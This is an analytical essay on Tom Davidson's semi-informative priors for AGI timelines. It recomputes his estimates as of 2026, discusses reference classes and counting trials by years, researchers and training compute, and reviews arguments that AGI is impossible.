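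Davidson thinks neither state of mind is reasonable for AGI and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. He bases this mostly on which updates seem sensible to him, and Sevilla and Erdil would like a more rigorous justification. The choice makes fairly little difference to forecasts to 2036, where going from 1 to 0.5 lowers the estimate by 2.5 percentage points if N is 100 and by 0.6 if N is 300. It matters more over longer periods. With N = 100, the same change lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

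Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a shorter, illustrated guide to Davidson's report, mistakenly gives his preferred first-trial probability as 4%. His preferred value is 1/300, which results in a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would mean N = 25 and a chance of about 15% by 2036.

### Counting again at the end of 2026

If nobody builds AGI in Davidson's sense in the last weeks of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with 10 years left until the end of 2036.

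| Estimate, with one virtual success | N = 2 | N = 100 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2020, as of 1956 | 98.5% | 39% | 18% |
| AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2026 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |

Every estimate has fallen by more than a third during six years of rapid progress in AI. Most of the fall occurs because the deadline is fixed, so each passing year leaves one year fewer in which AGI could be built. For N = 2, shortening the period from 16 years to 10 without adding any failures cuts the estimate from 20% to 13%. Adding the six extra failures lowers it only to 12%. For N = 300, their effect is less than a tenth of a percentage point, because anyone who thought AGI that hard to build already expected those years to pass without it.

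Failures so far and years remaining until the end of 2036 always add up to 80, so the formula's denominator stays at N + 79. The numerator is the number of years left, and the estimate therefore falls by the same amount each year, reaching zero at the end of 2036.

The median date also moves later. After n failures, it takes another N + n − 1 years to reach a 50% chance of AGI. Under Laplace's rule, the median was 2085 at the end of 2020 and will be 2097 at the end of 2026, so it moves two years later for every year that passes.

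None of this takes AI's progress into account. The only fact that enters the calculation each year is that AGI still doesn't exist, so the year of the Riemann proof counts exactly as much as an uneventful year in the 1970s. In 2021 Davidson thought that including evidence about progress would lower the estimate for the next few years, because AI was nowhere near running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. That argument would be hard to make about research now, and many forecasters think the evidence he left out would now raise the estimate.

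A forecaster can include AI's recent progress through a likelihood ratio. Suppose she thinks that the progress since 2020 was 20 times (an invented figure) as probable if AGI arrives between 2027 and 2036 as if it doesn't. Her estimate rises from 2.6% to 35% if she chose N = 300, from 5.6% to 54% if she chose N = 100, and from 12% to 74% if she used Laplace's rule. The 2.6% is therefore not a forecast that anyone should hold after considering this progress, but the choice of N still makes a large difference.

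### Gott's argument and the Pareto prior

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula as Laplace without any trials. His argument, applied to AGI, begins with the whole wait from 1956 until AGI arrives. If now is a random moment in that wait, the fraction of it that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Say that T years have passed. The wait will last more than t further years only if that fraction is below T / (T + t), so

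P(no AGI in the next t years) = T / (T + t)

With T = 64 and t = 16, this is 64/80, which again leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. At the end of 2026, with T = 70 and t = 10, the chance falls to 10/80, or 12.5%. Sevilla and Erdil derive the same formula by dividing Laplace's trials into ever shorter intervals. They recommend it to forecasters who have no better prior, but warn against it when the record is still short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. In 1957, after one year of effort, Gott's formula would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the next year.

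People asking about AGI may not be doing so at a random moment. One reader of Davidson's report objected that interest in the question grows as AGI gets closer, so most people who ever ask will do so shortly before it arrives. If the total number who have asked doubles every seven years, for example, half of them will ask in the last seven years before AGI. Someone who sees herself as a random member of that group should expect AGI very soon, whereas someone who sees herself as living in a random year should expect to wait another 70 years or so. The argument itself doesn't determine which description to use.

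Gott's formula and Laplace's rule also assume that AGI will arrive eventually (P(ever) = 1), since the chance of success they give approaches 100% as the number of further years grows. They can therefore estimate when AGI will arrive, but can't provide evidence about whether it will. Davidson deals with this by assigning some separate probability to AGI being impossible.

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, use a more general version of the formula, the Pareto distribution:

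P(no success in the next t years) = (T / (T + t))^α

With α = 1, this is Gott's formula. A lower α makes a long wait more likely, and Davidson found in simulations that α plays the same role as the number of virtual successes. With α = 0.5, the chance of success by 2036, as of the end of 2020, is 11%, in line with the Jeffreys prior.

Fallenstein and Mennen, however, apply the formula to an earlier event than AGI itself. *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein was a research associate, explains that they were predicting when people will have a clear idea of how much work remains. They compare this stage to an aircraft taxiing to the runway before it takes off. The change is sensible because visible signs precede some events. We can rule out a city on Mars next year without a formula, since the rockets and settlers would already be visible.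 The formula is more useful for predicting when such signs will appear. For AGI, it stops being useful once this stage has begun, and people now disagree about whether it has.

Under the Pareto distribution, the chance of success in the next T years, after T years of failure, is the same for every T. With α = 1 it is 50%, whether the effort has lasted one year or a thousand. Davidson rejects this property for the early years, and a low first-trial probability avoids it. With N = 300 and one virtual success, the chance that the second year succeeds after the first has failed is 1/301. After 30 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 30 is 8%, and after 3,000 years, the chance in the next 3,000 is 48%. By then the record of failure far outweighs the prior, and Davidson's rule gives almost the same results as Gott's.

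*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* uses this to explain when Laplace's rule is acceptable. The simple rule does little harm if the main reason to expect Christianity to last is that it has already lasted 2,000 years. For AGI, however, 70 years of failure are still few compared with an N of 300.

### A defence of Laplace's rule

When Davidson published his report, one reader argued online that Laplace's rule was better than he allowed. The rule gives high odds of AGI in the early years, but the reader thought this fit the optimism of 1956, when the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop hoped that ten men could make a significant advance in two months. The reader added that the length of a trial no longer makes a practical difference to the estimate, and that if AGI is ruled out until 2028, the rule gives about 10% by 2036, close to Davidson's 8%.

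Davidson answered that hardly any technology this transformative has come from so little effort. Even in his list of quick and dramatic successes, which left out the failures, the average wait was more than 50 years. He accepted the optimism at Dartmouth as some reason to raise the first-trial probability, but not to 50%. He also agreed that the length of a trial had stopped mattering, but pointed out that this happens only after Laplace's rule has assigned a probability near 1 to AGI having already arrived.

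Comparing 10% with 8% was a mistake because the two figures are based on different periods without AGI. Davidson's 8%, which also accounts for growth in research and computing power, is based on there being no AGI by the end of 2020. If there is still no AGI before 2028, it falls to about 4%.

The reader's best argument was that Davidson may have counted the same evidence twice. He lowers the first-trial probability because AGI is "highly ambitious", and then lowers the estimate again for each failed year. But perhaps people call AGI highly ambitious only because decades of work have failed to produce it. Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, since a machine that could automate nearly all labour was an enormous goal. He conceded that hindsight might still have influenced his range for N (100 to 1,000) and made it too cautious. If hindsight had raised N from 100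 to 300, it would have cut the 2020 estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 4.2%.

Even so, the 64 failures favour N = 300 over Laplace's rule by a factor of more than 50, because the chance of getting through 2020 without AGI was 82% with N = 300 and 1.5% under Laplace's rule. Someone who started out undecided between the two should have nearly abandoned Laplace's rule by now.

### Is AI research a series of independent trials?

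All the formulas based on trials assume that each trial has the same unknown chance of success. Under this assumption, the forecaster's estimate falls after every failure, but the true chance stays the same. But researchers learn from failure and their computers get faster, so the true chance should rise.

In the comments on a copy of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one critic called the assumption of a constant chance "obvious nonsense". The critic argued that the first attempts at an invention have almost no chance and later ones slightly more, until the prerequisites are in place and success becomes nearly inevitable. Another commenter replied that much innovation is a lottery. Edison tested thousands of materials for the filament of his light bulb, and could have found a good one early or late.

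The critic answered that Edison's search was only the last part of a longer effort. Ancient Greek inventors would not have produced an electric light bulb even in hundreds of years of trying. Humphry Davy had made short-lived electric lights by the early nineteenth century, and the first patent for an incandescent bulb came about 40 years before Edison's. A constant chance of success may describe Edison's few years in the laboratory, but it describes the whole effort poorly, and work on AGI since 1956 looks more like the whole effort.

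Davidson agrees that the assumption is literally false. One remedy is to start counting later. If AGI had no chance before 1967, ten years no longer count as failures, but with N = 300 the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated in 2020, only rises from 4.2% to 4.3%. He also built models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, so its yearly chance starts near zero and then rises. When he gave these models the same overall chance of AGI within a century as the simple model, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's after 20 to 50 years.

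In his most general reply, in Appendix 12 of the report, he drops the trials altogether. A forecaster can start with a curve for how long AGI will take. With N = 300 and one virtual success, the chance that it takes more than n years is 299 / (299 + n), which is 82.4% for 64 years and 78.9% for 80 years. If AGI hasn't come after 64 years, the chance that it comes in the next 16 is 1 − 78.9/82.4, or 4.2%. This is the same answer as before, but the calculation doesn't assume that one year of research resembles another, so a critic has to say what is wrong with the curve.

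Davidson expects that any other reasonable curve based on the same views about AGI's difficulty would change the estimate by less than a factor of two. To test this, he compares his curve with a flat one, in which every year from 1957 on had the same probability, 1/N, of being the year AGI arrived. He reports 5.3% for N = 300 and 16% for N = 100, against 4.2% and 8.9% on his own curve. But the flat-curve figures are 16/300 and 16/100, the probabilities as of 1956. They still need to be divided by the chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2020, which gives 16/236, or 6.8%, and 16/36, or 44%. The first is within a factor of two of his own figure, and the second is about five times as high. He could fairly answer that a flat curve with N = 100 makes AGI certain by 2056, which nobody in 1956 had grounds to believe. Still, the shape of the curve matters more than his table suggests, at least for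 people who thought AGI would be fairly easy to develop.

Davidson calls the argument in the appendix inconclusive and names an exception, a model that singles out 2020 to 2036 as a special period. He thinks such a model would be unreasonable for someone who knows only that AGI is hard and hasn't happened yet, and he is right. But the critic is describing someone who can see how many of the prerequisites are in place. If that person thinks AGI will probably come between 2050 and 2070, no choice of N and v can express their view.

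Part of the objection can be answered without such inside knowledge. The calculation counts 1966 and 2026 as one trial each, although far more people worked on AI in 2026, with vastly more computing power.

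## Choosing the starting chance and what counts as an attempt

A forecaster who weights each year by the effort that went into it still needs a first-trial probability, which is the chance, before anyone had tried, that one ordinary year of research would produce AGI. This probability affects the final estimate more than any other input. Davidson sets it with reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to AGI to supply a base rate.

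A base rate usually gives the chance of success within some period, so the forecaster has to convert it. With one virtual success, a probability q of success within the first T years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/N, where

N = 1 + T × (1 − q) / q

Davidson illustrates the method with an invented figure, supposing that researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years. N is then 1 + 20 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 61, so someone who thinks AGI is that kind of problem should use a starting chance of about 1/60.

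### Technologies that a serious field is trying to build

Davidson gives most weight to the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. AGI fits this class well because AI researchers have pursued it since 1956, well-funded laboratories are working on it, and most experts think it is possible in principle.

His supplement on this class, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists some of the successes. Physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and 15 years later they had built an atomic bomb. In 1927 biologists didn't know that DNA carries genetic information, and by 1957 they understood how it relates to RNA and proteins. Medicine took 62 years to get from folk remedies to most of today's classes of antibiotics, and engineers took 69 to get from no powered flight to a Moon landing. The average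 for the whole list is 78 years.

If AGI is like these projects, it had roughly an even chance of arriving within 50 to 100 years, which puts the first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson uses 1/50 as his optimistic estimate. His conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance within a century of sustained work. This allows for the possibility that AGI is more ambitious than anything on the list, or that it consists of thousands of specialised systems that need separate breakthroughs. His lower bound is 1/3000, because he thinks giving AGI less than a 3% chance in its first 100 years would be overconfident.

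Four of the list's ten entries are poor comparisons because they measure how long a technology took to spread after its invention. The steam engine was on sale in 1712, but its entry runs until 1860, when steam supplied 80% of power in the United States. The solar entry starts with the first panel in 1881 and ends in 2017, when solar supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity. These four entries average about 109 years, and the other six about 56. The wait for AGI ends when the first system exists, so 56 years is the better comparison, and it favours the optimistic estimate.

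Selection bias is a bigger problem, and correcting for it lowers the estimate. Davidson picked these projects because they had succeeded. He argues that AGI may still resemble them, because experts believe it is feasible and because a year counts as a trial only if a serious field keeps up the effort, which it probably wouldn't do for long on a hopeless project. He nevertheless divides the first-trial probability by 3 to correct for the bias.

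That factor of 3 is a guess, but a reader could instead count the failed projects missing from the list. Eight of the ten entries took less than 100 years. If the list left out k comparable projects that each went a century without success, the success rate within 100 years is 8 / (10 + k).

| Failures left off the list | Success within 100 years | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1/50 |
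| 6 | 50% | 1/100 |
| 22 | 25% | 1/300 |
| 78 | 9% | 1/1000 |

Choosing 1/300 therefore means assuming about two failures for every success on the list. That seems reasonable, or even generous to AGI, but nobody has counted the failures. Counting them would be hard, because abandoned projects are less well documented than successful ones.

### Other technologies being attempted in 2020

If AGI deserves a fair chance because a serious field is pursuing it, then so should every other transformative technology that such fields are pursuing. A high first-trial probability would then imply implausibly many transformative inventions. Davidson sets an upper bound on this probability by supposing that scientists were working towards ten such technologies in 2020. He expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years, or fewer than 0.25 on a stricter view, which leads him to upper bounds of 1/100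 and 1/300 respectively.

We can roughly reproduce the bounds by assuming that all ten technologies, like AI, have gone 64 years without success. A first-trial probability of 1/100 then gives 10 × 10/173, or 0.58, expected arrivals in ten years, and 1/300 gives 0.27. But the bounds depend heavily on how many technologies are on the list. Under the looser limit of 0.5 expected arrivals, the upper bound is about 1/127 for ten technologies and 1/327 for twenty. People could argue indefinitely about which projects belong on the list, so Davidson is right to put very little trust in the exact numbers.

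### Transformative developments

AGI would probably transform work and society, and very few inventions have done that. Davidson suggests two: the Neolithic Revolution, which brought farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years is a rate of 1/5000 per year, which would make AGI look very unlikely.

But technology now advances much faster than it did in the Stone Age, so Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. If 1957 contributed 1/260 of all the progress in human history, and that history produced two transformative developments, the chance of another in 1957 was 2/260, or 1/130. Other ways of measuring past progress put the chance as high as 1/40. AGI can't be more probable than a transformative development of any kind, so the chance of such a development is an upper bound on the chance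 of AGI. Davidson uses 1/130 in the full report, and *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary, rounds this to 1/100.

The bound is proportional to the number of developments counted as transformative. Adding the computer would multiply the bound by 1.5. If nothing so far has been as transformative as AGI would be, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of zero, which can't be right because it would rule out anything unprecedented. With two examples at most, this class is more useful as a warning against very high estimates than as a measurement.

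### Mathematical conjectures

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at how long notable mathematical conjectures had stayed open. It found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Developing AGI may resemble solving a conjecture if it depends on one deep insight.

This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least informative because building AGI is probably not much like proving a theorem. He treats 1/170 as a first-trial probability, which gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 after 64 failures. Whether those failures should count is debatable. If the 1/170 applies equally to old and new conjectures, a conjecture open for 64 years is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. Without lowering the chance for past failures, the probability over 16 years is 1 − (169/170)^16, or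 9%.

### From four classes to 1 in 300

Davidson combines the classes by judgement. He prefers a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and leans towards the higher end. If he had to pick one number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He would find it hard to justify anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50. Of the three point estimates (1/50, 1/170 and 1/300), only 1/300 is compatible with all the upper bounds, the strictest of which is also 1/300.

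The table shows what each choice implies, with one virtual success and with failures counted from 1956. The last column applies only if nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | Within the first 100 years | By 2036, as of the end of 2020 | By 2036, as of the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/200 | 33% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
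| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/500 | 17% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.93% |
| 1/2000 | 4.8% | 0.77% | 0.48% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.52% | 0.32% |

Doubling the first-trial probability nearly doubles the result at the bottom of the table but adds much less at the top, because the years without AGI count more heavily against a high starting probability.

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of 3 or more in either direction. Changing the starting chance of 1/300 by a factor of 3 either way puts the probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.6% and 8.9%, so uncertainty in this one input can change the estimate more than fivefold.

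### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and these have different base rates. A 70-year-old marathon runner who smokes belongs to the classes of 70-year-olds, marathon runners and smokers, and an insurer would get a different chance of death from each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have traditionally raised it against frequentists, who define a probability as the share of cases in which something happens.

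The philosopher Alan Hájek, who later reviewed Davidson's report, argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem also affects most rival accounts of probability. A theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief can avoid it by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then provides no basis for choosing among them. Hájek responds by treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, the chance of success given that AGI is the goal of a serious field and the chance given that it would transform society are different quantities, and both can be correct.

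That removes the contradiction, but a forecaster still has to decide which number to use. If she conditions on everything she knows about AGI, the only member of the resulting class is AGI itself, which has no track record. Wider classes have more data but are less relevant. For example, of the four classes, the one with the best data is also the one Davidson trusts least.

Davidson's reviewers proposed several other classes. One was very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, predicting the future, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last of these, so this class would suggest a far lower starting chance. Another was hard business problems. A third was the time between the first idea for a technology and its realisation. Computers took about a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, which would suggest a first-trial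 probability near 1/100. Probability theory doesn't make these classes worse than Davidson's. He can argue that AGI has more in common with antibiotics than with immortality, since experts think it feasible and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, but that argument relies on evidence about AGI itself rather than on a base rate.

Hájek and his fellow reviewer Jeremy Strasser also connected the problem to the number of virtual successes. The forecaster should choose a low number when several reference classes seem relevant but imply different levels of difficulty for AGI, as they do here.

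Broad reference classes can also fail to distinguish between definitions of AGI. Davidson concedes that his judgements might not change if the definition became slightly easier or harder to meet. "Ambitious technology" describes both a system that matches any human at any cognitive task and a system that does 90% of the tasks in desk jobs. The two could arrive many years apart, but the reference classes would give them the same starting chance.

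### When the attempts began

The start date determines how many failures are counted. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but also tests 1945, when engineers finished the first general-purpose digital computer, and around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols. He also tests a start around 2000, when, by one estimate of the brain's computing power, $1 billion could first buy a machine to match it. Failures before then may only be evidence that computers were too weak.

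The earliest date he considers is 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work and AGI would finish automating it.

| Start date | Starting chance 1/50 | Starting chance 1/100 | Starting chance 1/300 | Starting chance 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
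| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

(All figures are Davidson's, for AGI by 2036 as of the end of 2020.)

In the last row, a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research, which is absurd. Davidson corrects this by weighting early years by world population, economic growth, or technological progress, measured by French income per person. He scales the weights so that the years from 1956 to 2020 still average one trial each. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then amount to only 168, 220 or 139 trials, respectively. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3% under all three methods, compared with 4.2% when the count starts in 1956.

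With one virtual success, changing the start date has the same effect as changing N, because the forecast depends only on the sum of N and the number of failures. Someone who starts at 1/300 in 5000 BC and counts 139 failures before 1956 will make the same forecasts as someone who starts at 1/439 in 1956. Likewise, starting at 1/100 in 2000 is equivalent to starting at 1/56 in 1956. For forecasting purposes, then, disagreeing about when AI research began amounts to disagreeing about how hard AGI looked in 1956.

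### Counting researchers

The number of people working on AI has grown enormously since 1956, so Davidson also tries counting effort instead of years, using researcher-years (one person working for one year). If every researcher-year had the same chance of producing AGI, most of a fast-growing field's chance of success would fall within a few decades. Even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success, the forecaster would be as confident as ever of success in the next year. Davidson finds both results unreasonable for someone who doesn't know how hard AGI is.

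He therefore defines a trial as a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years so far. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. This suits someone who doesn't know whether AGI needs a hundred thousand researcher-years or a hundred million, and it also follows from a standard economic model of research:

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if the easy ideas run out. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady percentage rate, which implies that φ is below 1. Adding up the progress over time then gives

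A = k × R^(1 / (1 − φ))

where R is the total number of researcher-years and k is another constant. If φ is 0.5, A grows with the square of R, so every 1% rise in R raises the level of technology by 2.01%, however large R already is. Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and so each 1% rise in R does too. This last assumption is the one most open to dispute. If some threshold of capability matters, the improvements just before it are worth far more than the earlier ones.

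Davidson derives the first-trial probability for this new kind of trial from the one for years. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, so he treats a year of 4.3% growth as one typical year of research, with the same starting chance of 1/300. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades. The number of 1% steps in a year is proportional to the logarithm of that year's growth factor, so each year of AI research counts as ln 1.11 / ln 1.043, or about 2.5 typical years.

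The 64 years to 2020 become 159 typical years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40 more chances. With N = 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is

40 / (300 + 159 + 39) = 8.0%

compared with 4.2% when every year counts once. It doesn't rise by a factor of 2.5, because faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances. If AI had grown at 21% a year, the highest rate in Davidson's sources, the estimate would be 11%, and at 3% it would be 3.2%. A steady growth rate can never raise it above 20%, however fast it is, because the 16 future years always contain a fifth of the trials in the full 80. Higher estimates require effort to grow faster after 2020 than it did before, or a later start date.

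The estimate also depends on using 4.3% as the typical growth rate. Some individual fields grew at 8.6%, and using that rate instead lowers the estimate from 8% to 5.1%. If a forecaster had already assumed fast growth when she chose 1/300, the whole adjustment would count that growth twice.

### Counting computing power

Many researchers think AI has improved mainly because developers train it with more computing power. Davidson's third kind of trial is therefore a 1% rise in the computing power used for the largest training run so far. He would rather count all the computing power used in AI research, but the largest run is easier to measure and forecast.

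Since each 1% rise builds on the one before, k of them multiply the total by 1.01^k. Reaching a factor of 10 takes

ln 10 / ln 1.01 = 231 trials

and a doubling takes about 70. As with years and months, the size of the step makes no difference to the result if the first-trial probability changes with it.

Davidson still has to decide how much research a 1% rise in computing power is worth. He uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a certain level of image recognition by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 doublings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. He concludes that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of computing power, although he admits that research helps in other ways too. A typical year of research contains 4.23 rises of 1% in researcher-years, so it is worth about 21 rises of 1% in computing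 power. A first-trial probability of 1/300 per year therefore becomes roughly 1/6,300 per 1% rise in computing power.

Davidson counts failed trials starting from the amount of computing $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 10^11, and the largest run at the time, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. Together these give an increase in computing of nearly 18 factors of ten, or 4,087 failed trials.

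He assumes that computing becomes another 100 times cheaper by 2036. The largest run by then costs $100 million in his conservative case and $100 billion in his aggressive case. The table also includes the $1 billion he uses in his final central estimate.

| Most expensive run by 2036 | Growth in computing power from GPT-3 | Trials, 2020 to 2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2,200 times | 772 | 6.9% |
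| $1 billion | 22,000 times | 1,004 | 8.8% |
| $100 billion | 2.2 million times | 1,466 | 12% |

The first row, for example, is 772 / (6,326 + 4,087 + 771). If one doubling of research is worth one doubling of computing power, the three results rise to 13%, 16% and 22%. If it is worth ten doublings, they fall to 4.4%, 5.7% and 8.1%.

These calculations average about 10%, but Davidson's central estimate based on computing power is 15%. The difference comes from three other methods that compare AI training with the human brain or with evolution. Two of them count failures only from a recent date. Growth in computing power therefore accounts for only about half of the rise from 4% to 15%.

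| Type of trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start date of about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The number of virtual successes and the start date matter more here than they did for calendar years, because there are more failures to count. Using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the central estimate for researchers from 8% to 6% and the high estimate from 15% to 9%. Counting from 2000 raises them to 10% and 25%. Someone who accepts both changes will end up with a higher estimate. Davidson thinks the changes roughly cancel out, but they do so only for someone who gives them similar weight.

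### Spending since 2020

Spending on the largest training runs has grown much faster than in Davidson's conservative case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending reached Davidson's conservative figure for 2036 about 13 years early. Companies rarely publish such costs, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million and that the cost of the largest runs more than doubles each year. At that pace, the cost would have reached about $1 billion in 2026, which is Davidson's central figure for 2036.

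Davidson's average over all the methods was 11% in the conservative case and 20% in the aggressive one. He gave the two cases roughly equal weight, which led to his central estimate of 15%. Someone who had known in 2020 how spending would grow would have dropped the conservative case and raised the estimate towards 20%.

For someone forecasting now, the same growth also means more failures to count. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much computing power as GPT-3, which amounts to 746 trials. The conservative case has only 772 trials between 2020 and 2036, so nearly all of them had taken place by mid-2025.

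What matters now is how much further the largest run can grow. Starting from Grok 4, with Davidson's assumption about prices unchanged, the trials left before the end of 2036 give these results:

- $1 billion: 258 trials and a 2.3% chance of AGI
- $100 billion: 720 trials and a 6.1% chance
- $1 trillion: 951 trials and a 7.9% chance

The first of these is now too pessimistic, since it would mean that spending almost stops growing in 2026. The other two are well above the 2.6% from counting calendar years to the end of 2026, but below the 12% that the $100 billion case gave in 2020. Any training run larger than Grok 4's that has already failed to produce AGI uses up some of the remaining trials. A company that spends more on experiments, or on letting finished models work longer on each problem, adds no trials by this definition, even if its progress comes from that spending.

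Counting spending only as a number of attempts also ignores why it grew. Davidson thought a $100 billion run was plausible only if earlier investment had shown promising and profitable results. He notes a similar gap in his count of researchers, since people join a field that is making progress. The growth in spending since 2020 is therefore evidence that AI systems turned out to be useful, but it adds little for a forecaster who has already counted the milestones that attracted investors.

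## Allowing that AGI may be impossible, and averaging several priors

The estimates that count years, researchers or computing power all assume that AGI is certain to arrive if people keep trying, so they give a probability of exactly 0 to AGI being impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years is 3%, and this chance approaches zero over longer periods.

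No evidence can change a probability of 0, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and zero times anything is zero. A probability of 1 can't change either, because it gives the opposite claim a probability of 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid both extremes Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. Evidence can raise even a small nonzero probability. If someone gives a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and 10,000 years of research then fail to produce it, that probability rises to 79%, while someone who started at 0 would remain there and still expect AGI.

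"Impossible" here means that no amount of research would produce AGI. This is narrower than "never", since a war or a lasting ban could prevent AGI even if it were possible. Davidson also uses the weight on impossibility to cover the weaker view that AGI needs so many separate breakthroughs that a century of work has almost no chance of achieving them all.

### Why AGI might be impossible

The best-known argument that AGI is impossible comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that can express ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, can't prove some true statement of arithmetic. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a machine amounts to such a system. He reasoned that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true while the machine can't prove it, so no machine can equal the human mind. The physicist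 Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument and proposed that brains use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

The gap in the argument is that the mathematician can show only that *if* the system is consistent, the statement is true, and the system can prove the same thing. To show that the statement is true, she would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody could check this for a system as complicated as a human mind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed this out in 1960, before Lucas published. People also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls it a fallacy to assume that minds, human or machine, are infallible deductive machines. Even if Lucas were right, a system that missed this one kind of insight could still do virtually every cognitive task as well as a person.

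Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill rests on bodily know-how and a sense of what matters in a situation, neither of which people can write down as explicit rules. This was a good objection to the AI of his time, which consisted largely of explicit rules. It has less force against neural networks, which learn from examples. Dreyfus later doubted that networks would generalise as people do unless they had something like human bodies and needs. This prediction may be right, but each new ability networks acquire makes it less likely.

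*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. It rejects the usual reply that brains are physical and computers can simulate anything physical. Another reply doesn't depend on simulating brains. Engineers trained today's language models without an adequate model of the human mind, so the argument needs a further reason why the abilities they still lack would require one.

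### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the argument that looks most like a proof. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle, but they claim that nobody could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

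In this thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She needs to find a program, no longer than some limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. Her probability of finding one only has to be non-negligible.

The proof connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a stream of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable, meaning that (on standard assumptions) the time needed grows extremely fast with the length of the questions. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could apply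 it to the stream and test the resulting program on fresh questions. If the program beat chance, she would know she was in the first case, and if repeated attempts all failed, she would conclude she was in the second. That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so her fast method can't exist.

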